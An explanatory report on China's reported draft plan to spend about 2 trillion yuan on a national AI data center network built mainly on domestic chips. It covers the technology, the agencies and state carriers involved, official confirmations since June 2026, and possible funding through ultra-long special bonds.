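# China's draft $295 billion plan for a national AI data center network built on domestic chips

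## What are AI data centers made of, and who plans them in China?

In June 2026, Chinese government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Under the draft, Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, and state companies would connect the network by 2028. Whether China can carry out the plan depends largely on a few components that are very hard to make, and on agencies and companies unfamiliar to many readers outside China.

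An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that build AI models and run them for users. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of the largest, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle at full size and will cost $32 billion to build and equip. Much of that money goes on the chips and the machinery around them.

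### AI chips and their memory

Current AI models are very long lists of numbers, called parameters, and running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a relatively small number of powerful cores that can run any kind of program. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is less versatile but has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally designed for drawing images on screens. The American companies Nvidia and AMD sell the best-known GPUs, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative. In the Chinese debate, a "domestic chip" is an AI chip that a Chinese company designed, even if a factory outside China made it.

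However fast a processor does arithmetic, it has to wait if its data arrives slowly. A large model has far too many parameters to keep on the processor, so the processor has to fetch them from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 100 gigabytes. In the simplest design, the chip reads all the parameters once for every word it produces. If the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a good desktop computer's memory, the chip produces one word a second, however many arithmetic units it has. At 2,000 gigabytes a second, it produces twenty words a second.

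High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides speeds of that order. Manufacturers stack thin memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack, and place it beside the processor in the same package. Specialised memory companies make HBM, so a shortage can delay finished AI chips even when processors are plentiful. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (2026), limited Chinese supply of HBM constrains how many Ascend-class chips Huawei can assemble.

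### Foundries and process nodes

Most companies that sell AI chips don't manufacture the processors themselves. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the world's largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. A foundry starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds up the circuits in layers. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then add or remove material according to the pattern. A finished wafer holds a few dozen large chips, some of them faulty. Output therefore depends on both the number of wafers and the share of chips that work, known as the yield.

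A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technique. Its name, such as "7 nm", once referred to a length on a transistor, the switch that is the basic element of a chip (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Today the number is a label that need not match any length on the chip, and two foundries' 7 nm processes can differ. A smaller number still means more transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's most advanced stable process in June 2026 was called N+2, which Tom's Hardware rates as roughly equivalent to 7 nm.

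AI chips need advanced nodes because the chips can hardly get any larger. The machine that projects the circuit patterns can cover only about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, and the biggest AI processors nearly fill that area. To add arithmetic units, a designer has to use smaller transistors or join several pieces of silicon in one package. Smaller transistors also use less energy each time they switch, which matters a great deal in data centers, where electricity and heat are the limits. A company limited to an older node can still build a powerful system by using more chips, but it has to pay for more electricity and many more links between the chips.

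### From the server to the building

A server holds several AI chips, often eight, along with ordinary processors and storage. Servers go into racks, tall cabinets that, according to IFP, hold several dozen computers plus network switches and other equipment. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72, for instance, has 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall that takes up about half a square metre of floor.

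Data centers pack AI chips tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Within a server, or a rack like the NVL72, data travels over short, very high-capacity links. Between racks, it travels through switches and optical fibre, and each chip has less capacity available. AI chip suppliers therefore also have to supply or buy in a good deal of networking equipment, and a weak network can leave powerful chips underused.

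Packing chips this tightly concentrates their heat. Epoch AI puts the NVL72's power consumption at over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Modern AI data centers pump a liquid through metal plates on the chips because fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from such a small space. The liquid passes its heat to water, and large chillers release the heat outdoors, in some designs by letting part of the water evaporate.

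In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI divides a data center's power use among the GPUs, the rest of each server, the switches and management computers between servers, and overhead from cooling, lighting and electrical losses. This overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity the whole facility consumes divided by the electricity its computing equipment consumes. At a PUE of 1.25, every 100 kilowatts of computing needs another 25 for overhead. The power comes from the grid, on-site plants or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve.

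Where AI data centers can be built depends on power, and China is well placed to supply it. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation, 2.5% of Chinese generation and 90% of British generation.

### Training and inference

Training means building a model from data. To train a language model, computers run a batch of text through it, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with new batches over trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model to respond to users' requests, without changing its parameters.

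No single chip could train a leading model in any useful time. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers therefore divide the work among tens of thousands of chips. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different batches of text, and after every step the groups pool their corrections to keep the copies identical. A large model also does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split it across chips that pass intermediate results to one another many times within a single step.

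Training uses many chips, and they need fast connections because each step cannot begin until the chips have finished exchanging results from the last one. If the arithmetic takes one second and the exchange takes another, the chips stand idle half the time unless engineers can overlap the two. One slow link can delay thousands of chips. Training across several sites is possible, but each long-distance connection adds a point of failure, and Epoch AI's best guess is that training in a single data center will remain the norm in the near term.

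Data centers scattered across China could share inference far more easily than they could train one model together. Each user's request is independent of the others, so a cloud company can send requests to different servers or cities, though each running copy of a very large model may still occupy a whole server or rack. The distance to the user hardly matters, because on Epoch AI's figures a signal travels the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

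### Counting computing power

Engineers measure the capacity of chips and data centers in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds or multiplies two numbers that may have a fractional part. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 times that, or 10^18 FLOPS. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At about 0.3 PFLOPS each, those chips would total about 7.5 EFLOPS. The Abilene site should reach about 2,000 EFLOPS.

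Any such figure depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and need simpler circuits, and AI models tolerate a surprising amount of rounding. A chip that reaches 1 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers will typically reach about 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, if it is designed to handle both. The owner of a data center can therefore double its advertised capacity by quoting the 8-bit figure instead of the 16-bit one. The figures are also theoretical maximums, and real workloads fall well short of them.

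Chinese official statistics have the same problem. China's industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* in 2023. Its glossary gives FLOPS as the common unit without specifying the precision, and equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs. At the A100's rate, about 3,300 AI chips would supply 1 EFLOPS, though the two comparisons may well assume different precisions. The glossary also divides computing power into general-purpose, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing power. Intelligent computing capacity is the government's measure of installed AI computing power, and an intelligent computing center is, in effect, an AI data center.

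### Who does what in China

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's top economic planning agency. It works under the State Council, the country's cabinet, and in March 2026 it reported to the legislature on the council's behalf about the annual development plan. Bloomberg's sources named the NDRC among the drafters of the data center blueprint.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and electronics, so it has a say in both the networks and the equipment. The National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC, handles data policy and much of the planning for computing infrastructure. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls the NDRC the macro planner, MIIT the industrial regulator and the National Data Administration the data bureau. Their work overlaps, and they issue some documents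 jointly.

One project they share is the national computing network, an official programme to link data centers across the country so that users can draw on their computing power on demand. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) quotes the engineer Gao Wen as saying that using computing power "should be as convenient as using electricity". The programme has published documents behind it and is not the same as the draft plan, which is known only from Bloomberg's sources.

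China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are the state carriers, government-owned companies that run the country's telephone and internet networks. They also own data centers and rent out computing power. Under the draft plan, China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the new facilities. Capacity, a telecoms publication, describes this as a significant expansion of their role beyond running networks.

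Huawei, which began as a telecoms equipment maker, now designs the Ascend chips, builds servers and networks around them, and runs a cloud business, so it could supply most of a data center's computing equipment. It depends on the foundry SMIC to make advanced processors in China. SMIC also takes orders from many other Chinese chip designers, which all compete with Huawei for SMIC's most advanced production lines.

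Alibaba and Tencent are private internet companies that own large data centers. They run their shopping, messaging and AI services on them and rent out the remaining capacity as cloud computing. Alibaba also designs AI chips. Neither company takes orders from the NDRC the way a state carrier might, but both need the government's goodwill.

### What a five-year plan is

A five-year plan sets out the Chinese state's goals and priorities for the economy and society. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on March 12, 2026. It adopted a law on how such plans are made the same day. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the Communist Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the Congress reviews and approves it. The draft of the 15th plan that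 the State Council submitted contained 20 main indicators and 109 major projects.

Article 27 of the new law, reproduced in Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central government funds but no fixed sum. Officials must manage and spend the money under the ordinary budget rules. The Congress votes on those budgets every year, and the agenda in NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026) lists the plan and the budgets as separate items.

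The five-year plan's targets also do not all bind officials equally. In EUCLERA's English text of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to assign responsibility for binding targets in areas such as public services and environmental protection, but for industrial development it promises only favourable policies and laws. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), therefore calls five-year plans "high-level guidance". In the same forum, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University finds the 15th plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

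The plans influence both officials and banks. Article 34 of the law makes a region's or ministry's record in carrying out the plan an important reference in judging its performance, so officials have good reason to find money for what the plan favours. Triolo reports that major banks were increasing their lending to technology firms in March 2026.

The draft plan for data centers also runs for five years, but it is a narrower plan for one kind of infrastructure, not a five-year plan in this sense. Bloomberg points out that the 15th Five-Year Plan includes the idea of a nationwide computing network, but the 2 trillion yuan figure for the draft plan comes from Bloomberg's sources.

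## What was reported in June 2026, and what has Beijing confirmed?

Everything publicly known about the draft plan comes from one Bloomberg article of June 9, 2026, which other outlets soon repeated. Reuters, in *China prepares $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, attributed every detail to Bloomberg and cited no sources of its own. Chinese officials do not appear to have confirmed or denied the article. But they have since published a good deal about the national computing network, and some of it fits what Bloomberg's sources described.

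### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg does not disclose how many people it spoke to. It cites "people familiar with the matter" for the claim that the NDRC and other agencies are drafting a blueprint for a network of connected computing hubs. It also attributes the 80% figure to more than one person, but words it rather loosely, saying "the idea" is to rely on local suppliers, including Huawei, for at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips". Only one person said that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers and connect them. One person, possibly the same one, described the draft plan as a key part of the Six Networks, a government infrastructure programme that also covers water and electricity.

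Bloomberg is less clear about where the sum and the date came from. Its opening sentence states the figure of 2 trillion yuan over five years as fact. Its sources evidently knew of the figure, since they later explain how the state would raise the money and what the figure leaves out, but Bloomberg does not say who supplied it. The sentence about 2028 has no attribution.

The sources also told Bloomberg that the blueprint was still in early discussions and that details could change. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance did not respond to faxed questions, and China Mobile and China Telecom did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters also contacted the NDRC and the two carriers and got no immediate reply. Chinese ministries often ignore such requests from foreign media, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

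Bloomberg wrote that nobody had previously reported the investment goal. Trivium China disputes this because officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they presented guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. The two figures may not cover the same investments.

The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms, and Bloomberg says it is unclear how the unified network would work alongside their data centers. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, equal to a tenth of the draft plan's total. Investors seem to have expected private operators to benefit from the plan anyway. After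 Bloomberg's article came out, shares in GDS Holdings, a big Chinese data center company, rose by as much as 12% in pre-market US trading, and those of its competitor Vnet rose 17%.

Bloomberg gives 2028 as the goal for connecting "scattered data facilities" to one network. The spending would run for five years, which from June 2026 means until about mid-2031, so construction could continue for roughly three years after the network is in place. Some readers have probably mistaken 2028 for the completion date of the whole plan. The Tom's Hardware headline, which mentions a "projected 2028 timeline" that might run into the limits of Chinese chip production, could give that impression, although the article itself is about linking the facilities. The difference matters for chips in particular because Bloomberg gives no deadline for the 80% share, and a network connected in 2028 could consist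 largely of existing data centers with the chips they already contain.

### What was official before June

The idea of a national computing network was public well before Bloomberg's article. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March, the government promises an integrated nationwide network and a multi-tier system of computing facilities. It also promises to push ahead with "East Data, West Computing", a project that has steered computing work from the crowded east of the country to the west since 2022. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarised this part of the plan in the People's Daily on June 8, the day before Bloomberg's article.

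In April 2026, the Politburo, the small group of officials who lead the Communist Party, called for stronger planning and construction of the Six Networks, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). The six are water, new-type power grids, computing, next-generation communications, underground urban pipelines and logistics. The article explains the decision as raising the status of computing, which officials had treated as a supporting facility for one industry and now rank with water and electricity as infrastructure for the whole economy.

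On May 19, the data regulator followed with its digital economy work plan for the year, which includes a faster buildout of the network (Cheng, 2026, *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*). Bloomberg's sources were therefore describing a more detailed version of something the leadership had already ordered. That makes the outline of their story quite believable, but it doesn't support the details, since neither the Politburo's decision nor the five-year plan's general promises would require 2 trillion yuan or an 80% share.

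### The NDRC's June 18 statement

Nine days after the article, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao discussed the network at the commission's monthly news conference. According to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026), Li said that market forces would play a decisive role in building it, while the NDRC would "strengthen coordination and provide policy guidance". In the accounts from China Daily and the state news site China.com.cn, Li does not mention 2 trillion yuan, 80% or 2028.

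This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the account of Bloomberg's sources, who described a project that the state would mainly fund and state companies would mostly run. In 2013 the Communist Party adopted the formula that the market should play a "decisive role" in allocating resources, and officials have since applied it to all sorts of policies. The formula also does not exclude state companies. The state carriers are listed firms that sell computing power to customers, so an NDRC official could well count them among the market forces.

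A July forecast supports this reading. Hou Yu of China International Engineering Consulting Corporation, a state-owned consultancy, expects companies to provide more than 70% of investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026). The forecast doesn't separate state-owned companies from private ones, and it covers investment across the whole network, whereas Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan figure leaves out the private firms. The state could therefore be the main funder of the draft plan even if companies provide most of the investment in the network as a whole.

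Li also listed problems that the government had yet to solve, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). These included poor coordination between computing and the power grid in planning and electricity pricing, and inadequate technology and rules for monitoring computing power and directing work to it. These open problems are consistent with Bloomberg's caveat that discussions were at an early stage.

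In its July article on the network, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited an expert quoted by Bloomberg, who expected the network to spread AI agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, across industries. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had said much the same in the June 9 article. Xinhua used the praise to support the official programme, but this does not amount to endorsing the figures.

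### The plans that followed

On June 25, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a five-year plan for the energy system. In a passage quoted in National Business Daily's *两部门：统筹能源资源配置与算力设施建设 推动算电协同一体化发展* (2026), the two agencies commit to planning energy and computing facilities together. Bloomberg's sources had said China intended to integrate the power grid with the data center project, and the energy plan confirms that intention in general terms.

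The official statement closest to Bloomberg's central claim came on July 31, when Jiang Yi, another NDRC spokesperson, said the commission was working with ministries and local governments on a special plan or implementation scheme for each of the Six Networks (Liu, 2026, *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, Science and Technology Daily). Computing is one of the six, so the NDRC has publicly said it is drafting a document for the computing network. Jiang did not describe the document's contents, but cited an estimate by unnamed institutions that the network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, twice the sum in Bloomberg's article.

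On August 19, Yue Xiuhu, a deputy head of the NDRC, chaired a meeting on what officials call a "2+3+N" mechanism, through which the two state grid companies, the three state carriers and an open-ended number of computing companies would coordinate major projects. All five state companies spoke at the meeting, according to Yicai's *国家发改委召开“六张网”重大项目协调调度机制会* (2026). The carriers' formal role in the mechanism supports the claim that they are central to the network, but it does not show that they would operate most of the data centers. The "N" may include private companies, but Yicai does not name the computing companies that attended.

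MIIT published the most specific document, a five-year plan for the information and communications industry, on September 7. CCTV News's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026) summarises it. MIIT wants intelligent computing capacity to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 and large new data centers to keep their PUE, a measure of overhead electricity, below 1.2. MIIT also plans clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI chips. Capacity stood at 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2026. If MIIT's target uses the same precision, capacity would have to grow to about four and a half times that level in four and a half years. The target covers the whole country, including private data centers, so it doesn't indicate how much the draft plan would build.

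The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed computing infrastructure at around the same time. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reports that it asked for sensible siting, orderly construction, progress on key technologies and equipment, and support for companies so that supply and demand match better. On October 23, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, issued a national informatization plan, which covers digital technology across government and the economy. In the passage quoted in National Business Daily's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026), the commission calls for faster construction of the national computing network, joint development of computing, electricity and communications, and early research into computing in space. The passage gives no budget for the network, no share for domestic technology and no date for connecting it.

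### Is there an official 80 percent target, or a 2028 date?

No public official document from 2026 appears to contain the 80% figure. The closest is MIIT's September plan, in which the ministry promises greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips. Adapting is largely engineering work, such as getting servers, software and AI models designed for Nvidia chips to run properly on Huawei's. The plan's published summary gives no quota, and a data center could do all of this work and still buy most of its chips abroad.

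Other signs also point to an official preference for domestic technology. Jiang said in July that a supercomputing site in Zhengzhou was running 60,000 Chinese AI chips. At an industry conference in September, Chen Yangfan, the general manager of China Mobile, promised home-grown technology at every level "from chips to models", again without giving a percentage. The only 80% figure in Xinhua's coverage of the network is for electricity. GDS plans to get at least 80% of the power for its new sites in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, from green sources.

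Chinese agencies sometimes give instructions about chips without publishing them, so the lack of a published target doesn't show that Bloomberg's sources were wrong. Reuters reported in 2025 that the government had issued guidance requiring new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. That is stricter than 80%, and the draft plan would rely mainly on state money. The two could be consistent if the 80% covers equipment other than AI chips, but Bloomberg doesn't explain how the 80% would be calculated.

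The 2028 target has an official counterpart that predates Bloomberg's article. MIIT's action plan for linking up computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for common standards and connections between the "public computing power" of the country's leading computing companies by 2026. By 2028, public computing power across China was to be basically interconnected in a standard way. "Public" here seems to mean capacity that outside users can rent, whoever owns it. If so, the goal would cover Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services but not their internal computing. Bloomberg's sources may have had this deadline in mind, or the drafters of the $295 billion plan may have adopted it, but nothing published establishes the connection.

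In early December 2026, the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim in Bloomberg's article | Nearest official statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The state will spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years | Officials projected a similar total for data infrastructure in January 2025; the NDRC cited an outside estimate of 4 trillion yuan for the computing network in July 2026 | Unconfirmed as a budget for the draft plan |
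| The NDRC and other agencies are drafting a blueprint | The NDRC said on July 31 that it was preparing a plan or scheme for each of the Six Networks | Drafting confirmed in general terms, contents unknown |
| The draft plan belongs to the Six Networks | The Politburo's April decision covers the national computing network | Plausible, but the link to the draft plan rests on one unnamed person |
| State carriers will operate most of the sites | The three carriers are in the "2+3+N" mechanism that the NDRC discussed on August 19 | Central role confirmed, majority share unconfirmed |
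| Chinese suppliers will provide at least 80% of the technology | MIIT promised on September 7 to do more to adapt facilities to domestic chips | Direction confirmed, figure unconfirmed |
| The sites will be connected by 2028 | MIIT's older action plan has public computing power basically interconnected by 2028 | Same year, possibly different sites |
| The power grid will be part of the project | The energy plan of June 25 has energy and computing facilities planned together | Aim confirmed, cost unconfirmed |

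### Has a dedicated plan appeared?

Beijing has apparently not published a separate plan for the computing network. At the end of October, the Xinhua reporters Dai Xiaohe and Zhao Yining reviewed what the national plans published so far contained on the Six Networks. *从“十五五”专项规划看“六张网”建设* (2026) matches the power grid with a plan for the power system, underground pipelines with one for urban renewal, and logistics with one for transport hubs. For computing, it lists only MIIT's September plan, which also covers the communications network. The reporters had every reason to mention a separate computing plan if one had been published.

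Yue chaired another meeting on the Six Networks on November 5, with officials from MIIT, the finance ministry, the central bank and seven other bodies. According to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委召开“六张网”重大项目建设总体调度会议* (2026), departments were told to align their plans, issue supporting policies quickly, build up a shared list of projects and draw up a work plan for 2027.

So the drafting may be unfinished. The NDRC may instead have settled for MIIT's plan plus a list of projects, or a scheme may already be circulating inside the government. Jiang's wording in July allowed for a scheme, since he spoke of a special plan "or" an implementation scheme, and ministries can carry out a scheme without publishing it in full.

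## How much money is involved, and who would pay?

Chinese officials and news outlets have published several totals for computing and the infrastructure around it. They range from the draft plan's 2 trillion yuan to a five-year projection of 25 trillion yuan for all of the Six Networks, given in Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). The totals cover different things over different periods, and several overlap.

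| Amount (yuan) | Period | Scope | Source | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion | Five years from 2026 | Data centers in the draft plan, without those of private firms | Bloomberg | Spending goal in an unpublished draft |
| At least 5 trillion | Probably the same five years | The draft plan plus power grid integration | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Possible total |
| 4 trillion | 2026–2030 | New direct investment in computing networks | NDRC, July 31, 2026, citing unnamed institutions | Outside estimate |
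| 3.8 trillion | 2026–2030 | Information infrastructure, including telecom networks | MIIT, September 2026 | Indicator in an official plan |
| More than 7 trillion | 2026 only | Six Networks and "related key areas" | NDRC head Zheng Shanjie, May 2026 | Provisional estimate |
| 25 trillion | Five years | Six Networks | Caixin, August 2026 | Projection of unstated origin |
| About 2 trillion | Five years from January 2025 | National data infrastructure | National Data Administration | Preliminary estimate |

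### How the totals fit together

The 7 trillion yuan estimate for the Six Networks programme covers only this year, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026). The five-year total is much larger. The People's Daily gives more than 6 trillion yuan for water, more than 5 trillion for the power grid and about 5 trillion for underground pipelines. Adding 4 trillion for computing brings the sum to about 20 trillion, so Caixin's total would leave about 5 trillion for communications and logistics.

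But 25 trillion yuan over five years averages 5 trillion a year, well below the estimate for 2026. Either spending will fall after this year or the "related key areas" are very large. Zheng had also used the 7 trillion figure in March, before the Politburo took up the Six Networks. MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026) reports that he was then referring to government-led investment in fields such as transport, AI, education and medical care. The two estimates may well cover much of the same spending.

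The power grid also makes Bloomberg's larger total hard to interpret. If the data centers cost 2 trillion yuan and the total with the grid is 5 trillion, the grid's share is 3 trillion. But officials expect to spend more than 5 trillion on the grid by 2030. State Grid, the larger of the two state grid companies, plans to invest up to 4 trillion alone, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Bloomberg's sources may have counted only the grid spending that serves computing, or had the official grid figure in mind. Much of the grid work would go ahead without any AI data centers, since China also has to connect new wind and solar plants and strengthen rural networks.

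The 4 trillion yuan total for computing networks is larger than the 3.8 trillion yuan total for all information infrastructure, even though the second total includes computing. The most likely explanation is that the two totals count different investors. MIIT's 3.8 trillion figure includes data from basic telecom companies, such as the state carriers, and from internet companies above a certain size, according to a note in its September plan. If that list is complete, the figure leaves out data centers that local governments, electricity companies, banks and manufacturers pay for. The NDRC has not said whose spending the 4 trillion covers, or whether it includes things like power supply.

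MIIT's forecast of 3.8 trillion yuan by 2030 also looks cautious. It is about 3% more than the 3.7 trillion yuan for 2021 to 2025, a figure that *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026) omits. Yet MIIT expects intelligent computing capacity to grow to about six times its end-2025 level of 1,590 EFLOPS. Cheaper computing and lower spending on mobile networks could explain part of the difference. But Tencent alone would invest more than 1 trillion yuan in five years at its spending rate from the second quarter of 2026.

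### Was the 2 trillion yuan old news?

Trivium China called Bloomberg's figure old news because officials had given the same one in January 2025. Shen Zhulin, a deputy head of the National Data Administration, estimated at the time that projects related to national data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or about 2 trillion over five years (Zhu, 2025, *China to Finish Building National Data Infrastructure by 2029*). Trivium China also considers the sum small compared with American companies' spending.

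The investments are harder to match. The NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), which two other agencies co-signed, is mainly about sharing and trading data. The agencies want a single national catalogue of data, a digital identity system, data exchanges, and "trusted data spaces" in which organisations share data under agreed rules. One of the nine chapters covers computing, and it includes more AI computing at national hubs and a platform to monitor computing power and direct work to it, but no quota for domestic chips. The agencies call computing facilities "closely related to" data infrastructure, so it is unclear whether Shen's estimate included the cost of building data centers.

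Shen was forecasting how much money the projects would attract from all types of investors, whereas Bloomberg described a spending goal that excludes private firms and would rely mainly on state funding. His five-year period ends around the start of 2030, more than a year before Bloomberg's.

Some details do favour Trivium. The agencies called for a national construction plan for data infrastructure and wanted data networks and computing facilities fully integrated in 2027 and 2028. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports that an NDRC official promised at the launch to speed up work on a unified computing network. The draft plan could have grown out of this work, and planners could have kept the old total while changing what it pays for.

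Trivium is therefore right that neither the number nor the general project was new in June 2026, but it has not shown that the two sums are the same money. Chinese officials often give round totals in the trillions of yuan for this sector, so two matching totals are weak evidence of that. In 2022, for example, an NDRC official predicted more than 3 trillion yuan of investment in fields related to big data centers between 2021 and 2025, according to China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022).

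### Ultra-long special government bonds

Bloomberg's sources said the money would come mainly from central government debt and from state funds that invest in strategic industries. The only type of debt they named was the ultra-long special government bond.

"Ultra-long" typically means the government repays the loan after more than ten years. In April 2026, the finance ministry offered 34 billion yuan of 20-year bonds and 85 billion of 30-year bonds, according to Yicai's *China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026* (2026). "Special" means the government must spend the money on designated purposes. The government also leaves these bonds out of its official deficit, although they are part of broad government debt, according to MNI's *China NPC To Unveil More Off-Deficit Debt, Rate Cut Eyed* (2026).

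The current series of bonds began in 2024. Pekingnology's *China to sustain top-down, debt-fueled investment in major projects and security capacities* quotes a passage in which the premier proposed them that March to address funding shortages in major national projects. The government issued 1 trillion yuan of the bonds that year and set the amount at 1.3 trillion for both 2025 and 2026, according to Yicai's *China’s Special Treasury Bond Issuance to Drop to USD232 Billion This Year* (2026).

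This year's 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds is not enough to pay for most of the draft plan without big changes elsewhere. Of that total, 800 billion is for major projects, according to *China's treasury bonds to fund major national projects* (Wang, 2026), and 250 billion is for a scheme that encourages households to replace old appliances, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The draft plan would cost an average of 400 billion yuan a year, equal to half the money for major projects, which 1,459 projects already share this year. One batch in April gave 216.8 billion to 336 projects in areas including AI, urban pipelines and transport along the Yangtze, according to Xinhua's *China allocates second batch of ultra-long special treasury bonds for key projects* (2026).

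To fund the plan mainly through these bonds, Beijing would have to issue more of them or take money from other projects. It could also use ordinary treasury bonds, which Bloomberg's wording allows.

The bonds usually cover only part of a project's cost. In 2025, they helped fund about 8,400 equipment upgrades worth more than 1 trillion yuan in total. Major projects took 800 billion of that year's 1.3 trillion yuan in bonds, which left at most 500 billion for the upgrades, so companies and other lenders must have paid at least half the cost.

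Thirty-year debt also suits buildings and power lines, which can last for decades, better than AI chips, which operators often replace after about five years. A government that bought chips with 30-year bonds would still be repaying the debt after replacing the chips several times.

### State funds, bank loans and private capital

State investment funds buy shares in companies or projects, so the recipients do not have to repay the money on a fixed schedule. The best-known Chinese example, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has invested in the chip foundry SMIC. Bloomberg does not say which funds would contribute to the draft plan or how much they would provide.

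The government can also supply this kind of capital through what it calls "new policy-based financial instruments". State policy banks, which lend in support of government goals, raise the money and put it into projects as part of the owner's share. The government planned 800 billion yuan of these instruments for 2026, for all kinds of projects, including infrastructure.

State capital matters because banks rarely lend the full cost of a project. Suppose a data center costs 1 billion yuan and the owner has to provide 20% of it. If the state provides that 200 million yuan, the project can borrow the other 800 million. The state's money then makes the project possible, while banks supply most of the cash. China's largest banks also belong to the state, so even the loans are not private money in the usual sense.

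The NDRC appears to want this arrangement for the Six Networks. On September 2, it met officials from China Development Bank, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and the insurer China Life, according to an NDRC notice (2026). They discussed giving banks better information about planned projects, coordinating state investment with loans, and presenting attractive projects to outside investors. The NDRC also wanted to improve how projects set prices and fees, since investors need to know how they will recover their money.

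A week earlier, Caixin had reported that the NDRC was still working out how to finance the Six Networks. Bloomberg's sources were thus describing the funding for one part of the programme more than two months before the commission had settled the funding for the whole.

### What local government debt has to do with it

Chinese local governments have traditionally paid for much of the country's infrastructure. Many borrowed through companies they own, known as local government financing vehicles, and much of this "hidden" debt stayed out of the official accounts. Paying it down now uses money that could go into new projects. Local governments may issue 4.4 trillion yuan of special bonds in 2026, but BOFIT notes that part of this will go towards hidden debts and overdue payments.

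This makes central government bonds more attractive for a project as large as the one in the draft plan. A poor inland province may have cheap electricity and land for data centers but be unable to borrow much. If Beijing issues the bonds, the province can host the data centers without taking on all of the debt.

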